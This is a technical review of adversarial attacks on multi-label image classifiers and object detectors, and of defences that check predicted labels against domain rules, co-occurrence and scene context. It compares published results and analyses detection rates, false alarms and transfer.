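A consistency check looks for attacks by comparing the predicted labels with known relations between them, and flags the image when they disagree. If a classifier reports "bicycle" but not "vehicle", for example, at least one of those results is wrong, because of either an attack or an ordinary mistake. The check doesn't examine the pixels, needs no examples of attacks, and works on a classifier that is already trained. Its usefulness depends on the share of attacks it flags (the detection rate) and the share of clean images it flags (the false-alarm rate).

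Mahmood and Elhamifar's knowledge-graph check caught between 37% and 95% of MLA-U attacks but no GMLAβ attacks. It treats each rule as either satisfied or broken. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how badly the predictions break each rule, and uses the same measure in training.

### Turning rules into a penalty

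Melacci and colleagues write each relation as a logical rule and treat the probability p_c as the degree to which label c is true. "Not A" then has degree 1 − p_A, and "A and B" has degree p_A · p_B. The rule "if A, then B" fails to the extent that A is true and B is not, so its penalty is

p_A (1 − p_B).

For the rule "if A and B, then C", the penalty is p_A p_B (1 − p_C). For a rule that requires at least one label from a list, the penalty is the product of 1 − p_c over the labels in the list. The total penalty φ(x) is the weighted sum of the penalties for all the rules.

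Their introductory example has the labels "cat", "animal", "motorbike" and "vehicle". The table applies the example's four rules to invented predictions for a photograph of a motorbike. The four probabilities at the top of each column are in the same order as the labels above.

| Rule | Clean (0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0.95) | Only "cat" added (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8) | Everything off (0.05 each) | Consistent attack (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) |
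|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is an animal | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A motorbike is a vehicle | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A vehicle is not an animal | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| At least one label is present | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Total penalty | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch the second and third predictions but not the fourth. The last rule matters because an attacker can satisfy any "if A, then B" rule by making the classifier stop predicting A. In their experiments, Melacci and colleagues weighted the rule that forces a decision among the main labels at 10 and every other rule at 1.

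The graded penalty is smaller for borderline contradictions than for clear ones. If "bicycle" has a probability of 0.52 and "vehicle" 0.48, the penalty is 0.27, compared with 0.96 if the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The knowledge-graph check would treat both cases alike. However, small penalties from ordinary uncertainty add up. Two related labels that both have a probability of 0.9 don't contradict each other but still add 0.09 to the penalty, and ten such pairs add almost as much as one clear contradiction. Melacci and colleagues suggest giving each rule its own threshold when its importance is known, which would reduce this problem.

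### Training with the rules

The penalty first serves as an extra term in the training loss:

ordinary loss on the known labels + λ · (average of φ over the training images).

The rules add information only where labels are missing, since complete labels already satisfy them. Melacci and colleagues therefore labelled only 30% of the training images, and on two of their three datasets they also removed most of the individual labels from those images. For an image without labels, the penalty still pushes the network to raise its score for "animal" whenever it raises its score for "cat".

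The datasets were ANIMALS, with seven species plus 26 groups and traits such as "mammal" and "hoofs"; CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 20 broader ones; and PASCAL-Part, with 20 objects and 44 parts. The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50 and either trained only the output layer or also fine-tuned the last convolutional layer. For the fine-tuned network, training with the rules cut the average penalty on clean test images from 0.38 to 0.09 on ANIMALS, from 0.96 to 0.44 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.45 to 0.84 on PASCAL-Part. F1 rose by 0.6, 4.7 and 1.9 points, respectively.

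After training, the system uses the same penalty to detect attacks. It rejects an image if φ(x) exceeds a threshold τ, which Melacci and colleagues set to reject about 10% of clean validation images. This check adds almost no computation because the network has already produced the probabilities.

Training can also make attacks harder to detect. If the predictions satisfy the rules as well on perturbed images as on clean ones, the penalty can't be used to distinguish the two. Melacci and colleagues call the labels strongly paired in this case. Pairing is closely related to learned correlation, since labels whose scores move together under attack as the rules require will stay consistent even if the attacker does nothing to ensure it.

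### Attacks with and without knowledge of the rules

Melacci and colleagues designed their own attack, MKA, which lowers the score of the weakest present label and raises that of the strongest absent one, under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. An attacker who knows the rules adds the penalty φ(x), weighted by α, to the quantity being minimised, so that the attack also reduces the penalty.

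The experiments use two attackers. The black-box attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute network with the same architecture and ignores the penalty, but it knows that the main labels exclude each other on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100. The white-box attacker knows the network and all the rules. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the main labels before and after adding rejection. A rejected attack counts as a correct answer, and a rejected clean image counts as an error.

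| Fine-tuned classifier | Clean images | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, trained without rules | 98.6 → 92.7 | 51.2 → 88.9 | 25.6 → 39.3 |
| ANIMALS, trained with rules | 99.1 → 93.2 | 76.7 → 98.3 | 31.7 → 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100, trained without rules | 59.4 → 57.4 | 48.4 → 55.1 | 29.0 → 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100, trained with rules | 60.0 → 56.7 | 51.6 → 60.2 | 31.4 → 37.6 |

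The perturbation budgets were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. Detection rates can be estimated from the black-box accuracies. On ANIMALS without rule training, the attacked classifier was wrong on 48.8% of images and rejection raised accuracy by 37.7 percentage points, so the check caught about 77% of the errors. With rule training, it caught about 93%. On CIFAR-100, it caught only 13% without rule training and 18% with it, but the attack didn't cause many of those errors, since the classifier gets about 40% of clean images wrong.

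The rules for CIFAR-100 are a plain hierarchy, much like the one Mahmood and Elhamifar used. Melacci and colleagues found that attacked images often received a wrong class together with its matching broader class, which breaks no rule, even though the attack was not designed to change both. By contrast, the knowledge-graph check caught at least 84% of MLA-C attacks, which keep the broader labels unchanged. How well a hierarchy detects attacks therefore depends heavily on the attack, and a high detection rate against MLA-C is weak evidence that it will detect attacks that let related labels change.

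The white-box attacker knows the network's parameters as well as the rules, so the white-box column doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the rules. Even without rejection, this attacker lowers accuracy on the first ANIMALS classifier to 25.6%, compared with 51.2% for the black-box attacker.

Tests with AutoAttack, a standard collection of single-label attacks, partly separate the two advantages. In the white-box tests, three of its attacks used the network's gradients but not the rules. One of them, the targeted version of AutoPGD (APGD-T), reduced the same ANIMALS classifier's accuracy to 12.9%, and rejection restored it to 90.0%. Another, the untargeted version (APGD-CE), reduced accuracy to 21.9%, but rejection restored it only to 36.8%. On four of the five ANIMALS classifiers, APGD-CE did more damage to the defended system than MKA did using all the rules.

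Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE produces very confident errors in regions where the labels are paired. APGD-CE also uses restarts and an adaptive step size, which MKA lacks, so the MKA results probably overstate how well the check withstands an informed attacker. Combining APGD-CE's optimiser with the rule penalty would be a harder test. Melacci and colleagues note that the white-box attack always evades detection if the budget is large enough.

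A photograph of an albatross shows how the black-box and white-box attacks differ. The black-box attack changed the prediction to "ostrich", but the penalty rose above the threshold and the system rejected the image. The white-box attack produced the same wrong prediction, then lowered the penalty until the image passed. Neither perturbation was noticeable.

Neural Rejection, a detector that uses no label relations, rejects images whose features lie far from the training data. On the fine-tuned ANIMALS classifier trained without rules, accuracy under the black-box MKA attack was 91.0% with Neural Rejection and 88.9% with the rule check. Neural Rejection also did not reduce clean accuracy. The rule check did better than Neural Rejection when its classifier had also been trained with the rules, but Melacci and colleagues did not combine Neural Rejection with that classifier.

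### How complete and correct the rules must be

On ANIMALS, Melacci and colleagues removed the rules that mention "mammal", "bird" or both. The check worked better against the black-box attack when it had more rules, but even the smallest set helped. Results against the white-box attack showed no clear trend, as expected when the attacker uses whichever rules the defender has.

They also corrupted the rules by changing four of them, adding four false ones, or loosening four conclusions, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". The check still improved accuracy under the black-box attack in every case. Loosening did the most harm. The loosened rules are never false for a correctly labelled image, but they allow more wrong answers. With corrupted rules, rejection worked better on the classifier trained without the rules, because the one trained with them had already learned their mistakes.

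### Hierarchies, co-occurrence and scenes

Rules can come from what labels mean, from which labels usually appear together, or from how objects fit into a scene.

| Source | Example | What the defender needs | A clean image that might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic hierarchy | "Bicycle" requires "vehicle" | A knowledge graph that covers the labels | A bicycle for which the classifier misses the broader label |
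| Co-occurrence | "Toaster" is unlikely beside "giraffe" | Label counts, or a model trained on label lists | A toy giraffe in a kitchen |
| Scene context | A speed limit sign is out of place at a zebra crossing | Object positions or image features | A real speed limit sign near a crossing |

The label hierarchy gives the firmest rules, and it works even on an image with a single object, because that object has several labels above it in the hierarchy. A co-occurrence check has nothing to compare in such an image, which is a serious limitation on Pascal VOC, where at least 60% of images have only one of the original labels. However, co-occurrence can flag label combinations that no hierarchy forbids, and the defender can estimate it from data.

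*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, adds reasoning about parts as a further source of knowledge. In PASCAL-Part, for example, a motorbike must come with at least one of a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle. The survey describes co-occurrence as a potent defence in many real situations and states that logical rules need experts to write them. Melacci and colleagues argue that writing general rules takes less effort than labelling large numbers of images. Both can be true, since one rule covers every image but somebody has to know that it holds.

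### Detectors for objects in scenes

An object detector outputs each object's location as well as its label, so a defender has more to check. An attacker also has more options, and can change an object's label, hide the object, or make a false one appear.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check on top of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. Their system works in four steps:

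1. It connects all the proposed regions, and the scene as a whole, in one graph.
2. It updates each region's features with information from the others. This captures agreement between regions on the same object, relations between objects, and the fit with the background and the scene.
3. It records the region's original features and how the other regions changed them, which together form a context profile.
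4. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. There is one auto-encoder per category, trained on clean profiles of that category.

If an attack makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to the detector, the auto-encoder for speed limit signs receives the profile of a stop sign and should reconstruct it badly. A large reconstruction error flags the region. An auto-encoder for the background category handles cases where an attack hides an object.

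On Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, Li and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.95 in most cases. The AUC is the probability that the attack detector scores a random attacked example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method did at least 20% better than Feature Squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simplifying the image. The attacker knew the object detector's parameters and training data and perturbed one object or background region. The stated threat model doesn't include knowledge of the auto-encoders.

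This check uses more information than the predicted labels, which probably helps, but it depends on the internals of Faster R-CNN. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) removes that dependence. It turns each detected object into a "word" made of its category and its cell in a coarse grid, and the whole scene into a "sentence". A language model based on BERT is trained on clean scenes to predict a hidden word from the others. At test time, the system hides the detected objects, uses the model to predict them from the rest of the scene, and flags the image if the predictions and detections disagree too much. A defender can train the model on ground-truth labels and use it with any detector for those categories.

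The AUC was above 0.72 in most cases, 12% to 69% better than Feature Squeezing. Yin and colleagues describe the AUC as only 5% worse than that of the earlier context check. The gap between 0.72 and the earlier check's reported 0.95 is much larger than that, so either most of their results were well above 0.72 or the earlier check did worse in their comparison.

The experiments used only one attack method, on the grounds that the check uses predicted labels and not perturbations. This reasoning is valid for attacks that produce the same labels. But attacks with the same target can produce very different predictions for the other labels, as MLA-U and MLA-C do, so the choice of method can still affect the detection rate.

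Researchers later built attacks to satisfy context checks, as in *ADC* (2021).

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, that a check catches 72% of attacks, and that it flags 5% of clean images. The 72% is the knowledge-graph check's detection rate for MLA-U on ML-GCN with Pascal VOC, and the 5% is an assumption. Among 100,000 images:

| | Images | Flagged |
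|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 72 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,067 |

Only 72 of the 5,067 flagged images, or 1.4%, are attacks. Catching every attack would raise this to 2.0%. For half the flagged images to be attacks, the check would have to flag no more than about 1 clean image in 1,400. The same check is much more useful where attacks are common. If 1 image in 10 is attacked, 62% of the flagged images are attacks.

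Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) did not report how often their method rejected clean images. Melacci and colleagues measured these rejections, and their accuracy figures put limits on the rate. On ANIMALS, rejection lowered the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on clean images from 98.6% to 92.7%, so it rejected at least 5.9% of them, and at most 7.3% because it accepted and correctly classified the other 92.7%. The same calculation for all five ANIMALS classifiers gives rates between 5.9% and 8.2%. On CIFAR-100, it gives only lower limits, from 2.0% to 4.4%, because the classifiers misclassify so many clean images even without rejection.

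The assumed 5% is therefore realistic for a check of this kind. The best black-box result on ANIMALS was about 93% of errors caught, with 6% to 7% of clean images rejected. Even at those rates, if 1 in 1,000 images were attacked, only about 1.4% of flagged images would be attacks.

An AUC takes false alarms into account but doesn't determine their rate, which depends on the threshold. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked examples follow two normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to catching 75% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, or 50% at 1%. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to catching 21% and 7% at those rates. Li and colleagues' detector also judges regions rather than whole images. If each scene has 20 regions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of clean scenes will have at least one false alarm.

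### Why clean predictions break rules

The simplest cause is model error. Each label has its own threshold, so a classifier can predict "bicycle" while its score for "vehicle" falls just below the threshold. Clean images are more likely to break a rule when there are many rules. With 100 rules, each broken independently by 1 clean image in 2,000, about 5% of clean images break at least one. If each rule fails on 1 image in 100, the share is 63%. Training with the rules reduces these errors, but the average penalties on clean images show that it doesn't eliminate them.

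A rule may also hold only for the dataset it was written for. In PASCAL-Part, "hoof" implies "horse", but cows and sheep also have hooves, so a classifier that correctly recognised a cow's hooves would break the rule. The ANIMALS rules include "a bird that is a good flier is an albatross", which works for the seven species in the dataset but for very few photographs outside it. A defender who moves such a check from a benchmark to a real system may therefore get many more false alarms than on the benchmark.

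Unusual scenes mainly affect the co-occurrence and context checks. Gairola and colleagues found that classifiers recognise objects less well beside objects they don't usually appear with, so these checks will tend to flag the images where it matters most to trust the classifier over the expected label combinations. A vision-language model could judge whether a set of labels is plausible without a fixed list of rules, but it might also have difficulty with unusual scenes, as CLIP and OpenCLIP did.

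A person reviewing the flagged images can correct false alarms, but in the example above they would have to look at about 70 images for each attack. An automatic system that discards flagged images would lose about 5% of its ordinary input, and it would discard images with rare label combinations more often than images with typical ones.

### Attacks that end in a plausible set of labels

A label check can't detect a wrong set of labels that would be correct for another ordinary photograph. If an attack removes "person" and "organism" from a street scene and leaves the cars, the remaining labels would be correct for a street without people, so no rule about labels can show that this image contains a person.

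The Pascal VOC label hierarchy has 20 ordinary labels and 15 abstract ones. Suppose that all the ordinary labels are at the bottom of the tree, and that an abstract label must be present exactly when at least one label below it is. Each choice of ordinary labels then has exactly one consistent set of abstract labels. The check rejects all but 1 in 32,768 possible predictions, but it still allows all 2^20 combinations of ordinary labels. It therefore doesn't rule out any error in the ordinary labels, and only requires the attacker to change the abstract labels to match.

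That requirement may add little difficulty for the attacker, because the gradients of a label and its parent tend to be aligned. Co-occurrence checks do restrict the ordinary labels, but an attacker can stay within the usual combinations by replacing a car with a bus or removing one person from a list of common street objects. Learned correlation also helps the attacker pass these checks if it follows co-occurrence.

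Detecting a plausible but false set of labels requires evidence from the image itself. Li and colleagues' context profiles include some of this evidence, because the features of a mislabeled stop sign can fail to match the reported category even when the label fits the scene. But those features come from the network under attack, so an attacker who knows about the check can try to change them along with the prediction.

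## Transferred and universal perturbations across several labels

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target classifier can compute a perturbation on another network and hope it transfers. If computing a new perturbation for each image isn't possible, the attacker can prepare a universal one in advance and add it to every image. Label correlation still matters for transferred perturbations if different networks learn similar correlations, and for universal perturbations if a network's correlations stay much the same from image to image.

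A simple linear model shows what could carry over between networks. Suppose that each label's gradient on the attacked network is κ times its gradient on the source network, plus a part perpendicular to all the source gradients. A perturbation built from the source gradients then changes every score by κ times the intended amount. With κ = 0.2, a perturbation designed to lower the "bicycle" score by 5 without changing "person" lowers "bicycle" by only 1 and still doesn't change "person". The attacker can therefore keep the same direction but needs a larger budget. If κ varies between labels, however, some of the targets may flip while others don't.

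### Transferring GMLA between classifiers

In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar tested whether perturbations computed on one Pascal VOC classifier also fool others. They scaled the perturbations to ε = 0.1, which is ten times the budget of their main comparisons and about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Every attack except MLA-LP transferred. GMLA, which flips a consistent set of labels and tries to keep the rest unchanged, succeeded most often, with and without the consistency requirement.

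These rates cover only images on which the attack succeeded on the source network, so the source network's own rate is always 100%. If an attack succeeds on 20% of images on the source network and 80% of those successes transfer, the reported rate is 80%, but only 16% of all images fool both networks. The selection also favours images with label scores close to their thresholds, and these images are probably easier to attack on other networks too.

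This selection matters little for comparing how often MLA-U, MLA-C and GMLA flip a single target, because all three succeeded on at least 99% of Pascal VOC images even at ε = 0.01. It could matter a great deal for comparing how often they succeed consistently. If the 100% figure on the source network applies to that measure too, the test kept only images with consistent source predictions. At ε = 0.01, that would be about 40% of images for MLA-C on ASL and 99% for GMLA. Equal transfer rates would not reflect this difference, so the selection may understate GMLA's lead. The test also provides little evidence about transfer at the usual, much smaller budget.

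### One perturbation per label

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to any image. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, start from a direct method that they call the oracle. For a target set Ω, it looks for the perturbation u that maximises

Σ_(k in Ω) H_k(u) − γ · Σ_(q not in Ω) R_q(u), subject to ‖u‖_∞ ≤ ε.

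H_k is the average cross-entropy loss on target label k after the perturbation, and γ sets the weight of a penalty for non-target flips:

R_q(u) = average of max{ 0, −tanh( f_q(x) · f_q(x + u) ) }.

This penalty, unlike MLA-C's, is zero as long as the label's score keeps its sign. If the score goes from 2 to −0.5, the penalty is 0.76, and if it goes to −3, the penalty is almost 1. Because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, the penalty does little to restore a label that has flipped by a wide margin.

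The oracle needs a separate training run for every target set. With 25 labels there are 2^25 sets, about 34 million, and 53,130 of them contain exactly five labels. The compositional method instead learns one perturbation u_i per label and adds them up for any set:

u_Ω = Σ_(i in Ω) u_i.

Training time and storage then grow linearly with the number of labels. The attacker can assemble a perturbation for a new set of labels without further training.

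Mahmood and Elhamifar assume that the perturbations for different labels are orthogonal, but their printed training algorithm, which clips each perturbation to the budget, has no step that enforces this. The assumption can hold even if the labels' gradients are aligned. Suppose two present labels have margins of 1 and unit-length gradients with cosine 0.8. Two orthogonal perturbations of length 1.12 can each lower one score by 1 and the other by 0.5. Each perturbation flips only its own label, and their sum flips both. But the sum has length 1.58, whereas a perturbation designed for the pair needs a length of only 1.05 because the gradients are aligned. The attacker accepts the larger perturbation to avoid training on every pair.

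Adding perturbations that were trained separately for each label works badly, and clipping is one likely reason. If every entry of each perturbation is +ε or −ε, with independent signs, and the attacker clips each entry of the sum to [−ε, ε], each perturbation keeps on average half of its first-order effect with two labels, 38% with five and 18% with 20.

The compositional method trains each perturbation together with others. In the more successful version, CMLUβ, each step adds random fractions of other labels' perturbations to u_k, the perturbation for label k, and adjusts u_k so that label k still flips. CMLUβ also penalises flips of labels whose perturbations are not in the combination. Another version, CMLUα, searches for the combination of other perturbations that interferes most with u_k and trains u_k against it.

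### Results against the oracle

Mahmood and Elhamifar used ε = 0.05 and a subset of labels from each dataset: 25 from NUS-WIDE, 40 from MS-COCO and 100 from OpenImages. Even with these subsets, training the oracle for every target set would have taken too much computation, so they tested a sample of target sets.

The table shows the percentage of OpenImages photographs for which every target label flipped on the ASL model, with the non-target flip rate in brackets. NAG is a generative network adapted to produce perturbations for combinations of labels.

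| Method | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets | 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, trained for each set | 97.6 (0.64) | 97.9 (0.80) | 95.7 (0.96) | 96.3 (1.05) | 96.8 (1.47) |
| Perturbations trained alone, then summed | 97.6 (0.64) | 29.6 (0.71) | 0.4 (0.20) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NAG | 95.9 (0.81) | 92.1 (0.89) | 89.7 (1.07) | 79.9 (1.42) | 84.2 (1.84) |
| CMLUβ | 97.3 (0.72) | 95.8 (0.80) | 95.2 (0.98) | 94.8 (1.06) | 95.2 (1.67) |

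The methods in the second and fourth rows both add together one perturbation per label. The difference in their results shows that labels are too dependent on each other for an attacker to train the perturbations separately and combine them later. CMLUβ succeeds because it trains each perturbation to work in combination with the others. NAG also succeeds often, but it flips more non-target labels, so Mahmood and Elhamifar infer that it attacks groups of labels together.

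On NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, with one to five targets, CMLUβ again came closest to the oracle. With one target on NUS-WIDE and the ASL model, CMLUβ succeeded on 97.6% of images and flipped 8.0% of non-target labels, while the oracle succeeded on 98.9% and flipped 6.2%. With five targets, their non-target flip rates were nearly equal, at 7.9% and 8.1%. On MS-COCO, CMLUβ flipped 8.9% of non-target labels with one target and 9.6% with five, compared with 6.5% and 8.7% for the oracle.

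These rates of stray flips are high. Even if the MS-COCO rate counts only the 40 chosen labels, 8.9% is three or four labels per image, more than an average MS-COCO photograph contains. In the 2024 experiments, perturbations made for individual images were much more precise, and MLA-C flipped 0.7% of unrelated labels on NUS-WIDE with ASL. The comparison is rough because the budgets and label lists differ, but the oracle's high rate suggests that the imprecision comes mostly from using one pattern for all images rather than from adding perturbations together.

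CMLUβ's near tie with the oracle also depends on a large perturbation budget. For one target on NUS-WIDE, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered success to 84.2% for CMLUβ and 94.9% for the oracle. At ε = 0.01, success fell to 38.5% and 63.5%. Perturbations that must work in many combinations are less efficient, even when the attacker uses only one perturbation.

### Whether correlated targets fare worse

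The reported success rates are averages over target sets and do not separate strongly correlated targets from weakly correlated ones. The evaluation uses only images that contain every target label, so it excludes sets of labels that never appear together in a photograph, and every successful flip removes a label. Alignment between the targets' gradients should help with such flips. The results do not cover the harder case of removing one label while adding a correlated one.

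On NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar raised the weight setting for the non-target penalty from 15 to 30. CMLUβ's non-target flip rate fell from 8.3% to 6.6%, but its success rate also fell, from 98.5% to 85.5%. The oracle's success rate fell less, from 99.1% to 93.1%. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute the trade-off to correlations between target and non-target labels, which is plausible but unconfirmed because they did not measure those correlations in this test.

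A universal perturbation is also poorly suited to keeping predictions consistent with a label hierarchy. The labels that must change along with "bicycle" depend on what else is in the image, and a fixed pattern can't adapt to that. An attacker who knows each image's labels could use the compositional method to assemble a different sum of perturbations for each image with little computation, but the result would no longer be universal.

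### Universal perturbations on another network

Mahmood and Elhamifar also tested universal perturbations on a network other than the one used to train them. The table gives the success rates of CMLUβ in percent. The columns headed "independent" are calculated by raising the one-target rate to the third or fifth power, which gives the rate expected if each target flipped independently with the same probability.

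| Trained on → tested on | 1 target | 3 targets | 3, independent | 5 targets | 5, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL → ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 89.9 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 75.4 | 58.7 |
| ASL → ML-Decoder, MS-COCO | 42.9 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| ML-Decoder → ASL, NUS-WIDE | 33.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ML-Decoder → ASL, MS-COCO | 64.8 | 34.5 | 27.2 | 21.2 | 11.4 |

In three of the four cases, several targets flip together more often than the benchmark predicts, and the oracle's rates show the same pattern. Label correlation on the attacked network could cause this, but so could differences between images, since an image that is easy to attack for one label may be easy to attack for all of them. The ML-Decoder perturbations for NUS-WIDE go against the pattern, so success with one label does not reliably predict success with several.

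CMLUβ often transferred better than the oracle. With one target on MS-COCO, for example, 42.9% of its attacks transferred from ASL to ML-Decoder, compared with 34.6% for the oracle. Training a perturbation to work despite interference may also make it less dependent on the details of one network.

### Generators for scenes with several objects

A generative attack trains a network to turn any clean image into a perturbed one in a single pass. The attacker trains this generator against a surrogate classifier and then uses it on classifiers they know nothing about. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP to build such an attack for scenes with several objects.

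The generator's loss has three parts. One pushes the surrogate's features for the perturbed image away from those for the clean image, and another pushes them away from CLIP's representation of the clean image. The third pulls them towards CLIP's representation of text describing a different scene, such as "car and bicycle" for a picture of a sofa and a bottle.

GAMA uses label co-occurrence only to choose its texts. Each text names two labels that appear together in at least one training image, regardless of how often they do. From a random sample of these texts, GAMA picks the one with the lowest CLIP similarity to the image. The co-occurrence filter excludes implausible scenes but doesn't estimate which labels will flip together. The ablation tests the two CLIP losses but not the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

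The next table shows how well GAMA transfers to classifiers trained on a different multi-label dataset. Each figure is the average accuracy of six victim classifiers in percent, measured with a multi-label score, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The perturbation budget was 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Without an attack, the averages were 66.6% on MS-COCO and 82.7% on Pascal VOC.

| Surrogate | VOC → MS-COCO, best earlier attack | VOC → MS-COCO, GAMA | MS-COCO → VOC, best earlier attack | MS-COCO → VOC, GAMA |
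|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 32.6 | 16.4 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 48.1 | 23.3 |

GAMA was the stronger attack in five of the six comparisons, but the choice of CLIP model had a large effect. In one test on Pascal VOC, changing CLIP's image encoder from ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32 raised the victim models' average score from 32.7% to 50.1%. That variation makes it hard to attribute GAMA's results to its use of co-occurrence.

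Aich and colleagues also checked whether the labels predicted for attacked images formed pairs found in the dataset. GAMA had the highest harmonic mean of the share of valid pairs and the misclassification rate. Its predictions were not necessarily the most plausible, because a high misclassification rate can offset a lower share of valid pairs. For example, an attack with 50% valid pairs and 80% misclassification scores 0.62, while one with 70% valid pairs and 50% misclassification scores 0.58. The check also favours GAMA because it uses the same co-occurrence matrix as GAMA's text filter.

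Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) present a related attack that uses no co-occurrence information in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*. Their LPD-Attack exploits the visual differences between parts of a busy scene. It compares small patches of the surrogate's feature maps, making a patch of the perturbed image unlike the clean patch at the same place and more like clean patches from elsewhere in the image. For example, a patch on a person's head might come to resemble one on a bicycle tyre. The method needs no object outlines, and the patches need not correspond to whole objects.

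On multi-label classifiers, LPD-Attack did about as well as the best earlier generative attack. When the researchers trained it on Pascal VOC and tested it on MS-COCO, it lowered average accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 39.8% for the earlier attack. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 52.1% and 51.8%. LPD-Attack made large gains on single-label ImageNet classifiers, where training on Pascal VOC lowered accuracy to 45.1%, compared with 69.9% for the earlier attack. Local differences within a scene therefore seem to help perturbations transfer, but these results don't show an advantage in handling several labels.

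Results for generative attacks are also hard to compare across papers. The GAMA and LPD-Attack papers both trained the earlier attack GAP on Pascal VOC with VGG19 as the surrogate and tested it on MS-COCO classifiers at the same budget. GAP reduced the VGG19 victim to 20.6% in the GAMA paper and 31.1% in the LPD-Attack paper. The order was reversed for ResNet-152, with 58.7% in the GAMA paper and 45.0% in the LPD-Attack paper.

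### Attacks on the top k labels

Some image taggers return a fixed number of labels, the k with the highest scores, instead of every label above a threshold. Labels then compete for places, much as classes do in a single-label classifier. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, designed attacks for this case. Their untargeted attack tries to push every true label out of the top k by reducing

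max{ 0, (highest score of a true label) − (score in place k + 1) }.

Their targeted attack tries to fill the top k with chosen wrong labels by reducing the difference between the sum of the k highest scores and the sum of the target labels' scores. This difference is zero only when the target labels score as high as the top k. A universal version of the untargeted attack averages the loss over many images. All three attacks replace the ranking with a continuous expression based on averages of the highest scores, which is easier to optimise.

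The attacks use no information on co-occurrence or meaning, but the alignment of label gradients affects how easily they can change the ranking. Swapping the order of two labels requires changing the difference between their scores. If the gradients have length one and cosine ρ, and the scores differ by 1, the shortest perturbation that makes the scores equal has length 1/√(2 − 2ρ). This length is 0.71 at ρ = 0, 1.58 at ρ = 0.8 and 3.16 at ρ = 0.95. Replacing "fork" with "knife" is therefore hard if the network responds to them in similar ways. Replacing both with labels that the network detects from other evidence is easier, and an untargeted attack is free to do so.

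Hu and colleagues report that earlier multi-label attacks were not effective in the top-k setting. But their algorithm, as printed, can stop before it achieves its stated aim. It stops once the true labels and the top k labels each include a label that the other set lacks. If the true labels are "person" and "dog" and the top three are "person", "cow" and "chair", the algorithm stops even though "person" is still in the top three.

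### Attacks that only query the classifier

A black-box attacker without a surrogate can send images to the classifier and observe its outputs. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks the top K labels using only the scores the classifier returns. The attack adds random low-frequency noise to the image and records how each target label's probability changes. It weights the noise patterns by these changes to estimate a useful direction, then moves the image until it crosses the decision boundary. From there it searches along a semicircle for boundary points closer to the original image.

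Each query returns the scores of all labels, so the attacker can observe how the scores change together without first extracting a correlation matrix. In principle, the same queries could provide a rough gradient estimate for every label, though the signal would be faint for labels with probabilities near 0 or 1. Reza and colleagues adapt the weights of the target classes according to how each query affects them, but do not explicitly model relations between labels.

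Other black-box attacks use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines them and retains the better ones. *Multi-Label Black-box Attacks via Evolutionary Structured Many-objective Adversarial Perturbations*, a manuscript on tabular data, describes an attack by Kong and colleagues that applies differential evolution to multi-label images, with new rules for scoring and combining candidates. Mahmood and Elhamifar also cite a 2024 attack by Kong and colleagues that uses only the predicted labels. This makes correlation harder to learn about, because a label's score can move most of the way to its threshold without changing the prediction.

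Commercial image taggers are an obvious target for such attacks. Reza and colleagues name Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and similar services as applications in which top-K labels matter, but the experiments they summarise use classifiers for ImageNet and Pascal VOC. Aich and colleagues show examples in which GAMA's perturbations changed the top two Pascal VOC labels predicted by CLIP, a vision-language model. GAMA's generator was trained using CLIP, so these examples don't test transfer to a new model, and there are too few of them to show how often the attack works or which labels change together.
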